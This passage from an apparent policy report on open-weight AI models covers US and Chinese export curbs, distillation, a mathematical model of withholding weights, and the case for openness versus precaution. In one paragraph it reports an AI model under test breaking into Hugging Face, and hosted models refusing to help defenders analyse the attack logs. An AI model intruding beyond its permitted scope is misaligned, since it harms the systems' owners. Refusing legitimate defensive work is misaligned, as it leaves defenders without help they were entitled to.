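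The administration responded by treating openness and theft as separate issues. In July it defended open-weight models but accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an Anthropic model (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Its August framework for testing models explicitly placed no restrictions on open models after their release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). By mid-October the administration had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases.

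A ban could still stop most business use, because cloud companies and large employers obey the law, but it could not stop people from using private copies. Just Security published an argument that a rushed ban was bound to fail for that reason. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any model into the American market, Chinese or not, if it passes tests for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks. That would treat developers more equally and give Chinese companies a reason to cooperate, but it could not stop the use of private copies either.

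The government has done more to restrict Chinese companies' future models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November limits their use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) calls it an interim final rule, which takes effect while the department can still revise it. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Open-weight developers who distil hosted models can therefore make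 slower progress when the hosts make this harder.

### Chinese restrictions

Beijing could do more than Washington to stop the supply of new Chinese weights. In July 2026 Chinese authorities talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Xi also called for security and control, and Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

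On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the country's list of controlled exports, and they took public comments until 15 November. Companies would have to register before exporting these technologies. The rules would ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could release models openly, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

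*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) also says that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, because the proposal covers transfers of the technology itself. The United States did the reverse in June 2026. It treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export but left open weights unrestricted. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because foreign users of a hosted model still depend on a company that Beijing can control.

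Open weights protect a country against an American shutdown less reliably than they first appear to, because Beijing has power over future releases. Woodward and Rogoyski call them "more politically exposed than is commonly assumed". A country that keeps K3 in reserve can go on using it, but can get an equally good successor only if Beijing permits it and the United States tolerates it.

### Whom withholding delays

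Commey offers a simple mathematical model of what a developer achieves by keeping its weights private. The result depends on who is first to find a substitute, which people might do by stealing the weights, training a similar model, distilling a hosted one or waiting for a competitor's release.

The model gives each group a substitution rate, λ, which stays constant over time. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. With Commey's illustrative rates, the results after one year are:

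| Group | Substitution rate per year | Average wait | Chance of still having no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries, such as state hackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | Close to 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 |

Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once. By the end of the year, release adds nothing for anyone who would have found a substitute by then, so the last column also shows the average capability that release adds. Defenders gain 0.50 of the model's capability and capable adversaries gain 0.39, so withholding the weights would have denied more capability to defenders than to the adversaries it was meant to stop.

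But casual misusers gain nearly everything from an open release, because they might misuse a model they could download but would never steal weights or train a model themselves. Withholding the weights delays these people most, and the comparison between defenders and state hackers leaves them out.

The result also assumes that the model is equally useful for attack and defence. In Commey's main example, it is slightly more useful to adversaries, so the gains are closer, at about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were much more useful for attack, adversaries would gain more from release than defenders, despite finding substitutes faster.

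Nobody has measured these rates, and they may be closer together than Commey assumes. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, attackers and defenders can both download it that day. Attackers are faster only if they have other routes, such as theft, or if defenders cannot use the available models. A law that barred American hospitals from using Chinese models would give attackers that advantage, because criminals would ignore it.

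#### When a head start helps

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders before publishing it. Project Glasswing gave defenders a similar head start, though Anthropic never planned to release the weights. In Commey's model, this helps only if the defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

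μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders beat the adversaries when they have unlimited time, and the second allows for the deadline. Commey's example sets μ at 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. A three-month head start then succeeds 42 per cent of the time and a year's succeeds 70 per cent of the time. No head start, however long, could do better than 72 per cent.

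How quickly defenders work matters more than how long the release is delayed. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a year's head start is enough only 11 per cent of the time. A developer that wants to protect hospitals might therefore achieve more by paying engineers to install fixes than by delaying the release a few more months.

#### Why the model does not favour release

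Commey also compares four policies, weighing their benefits against the harm from misuse and the loss from being unable to undo a release. With the illustrative figures, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start of about 1.7 years, then publish with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, permanent hosting is third, and publication with minimal safeguards is last. Safeguards discourage some casual misusers, even though skilled users can remove them.

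The best option changes with the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start in 31.3 per cent, permanent hosting in 18.3 per cent and minimal safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These percentages depend on the range of values tested, so they are not odds. Widening the range raised the share for permanent hosting to 32.3 per cent. Permanent hosting did best where casual misuse was most harmful. The model shows what a developer would need to know to justify either choice, but the developer would have to get that information elsewhere.

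### Openness by default or precaution

People who favour openness by default want developers to publish weights unless someone shows that a particular release would be dangerous. Users keep an open model even if a government sends a letter or a company changes its products. They can also keep confidential data on their own machines and study how the model works, which helps safety researchers at AISI, among others. Gomes adds that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs, so many countries' best chance of running AI themselves is to download a small model.

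The best practical example is a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the hosted models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. The intruder turned out to be an AI model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

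The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders during an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing every model, because hosted services could give identified emergency teams a less restricted version. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model in reserve.

Gomes also argues that restricting open models would push people towards services with even less supervision. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of controlled AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and many employees use chatbots their employers have banned. These examples show that some people evade restrictions, but not that evasion would cause more harm than the restrictions prevented.

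The case for precaution begins with the fact that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. AISI relies on open weights for some of its own research, but still concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Defenders of openness reply that one developer's caution achieves little if another publishes a similar model three months later. This argument is strong when the rival's model already exists, but much weaker when every developer uses it to excuse going first, because the leading open-weight developer decides when everyone gets a new ability. DeepSeek's policy reflects this by applying stricter conditions to models that would set a new record.

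The balance may also differ between cyberattacks and biology. Someone who finds a software flaw can often send a fix to millions of computers within days, and a published model can help write that fix. A new vaccine takes months to test and produce, and a single person misusing a model could start an outbreak. Publishing weights by default is therefore easier to defend for a model that is mainly good at programming than for one that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. But developers can't always release the first ability without the second, because the same weights may contain both.
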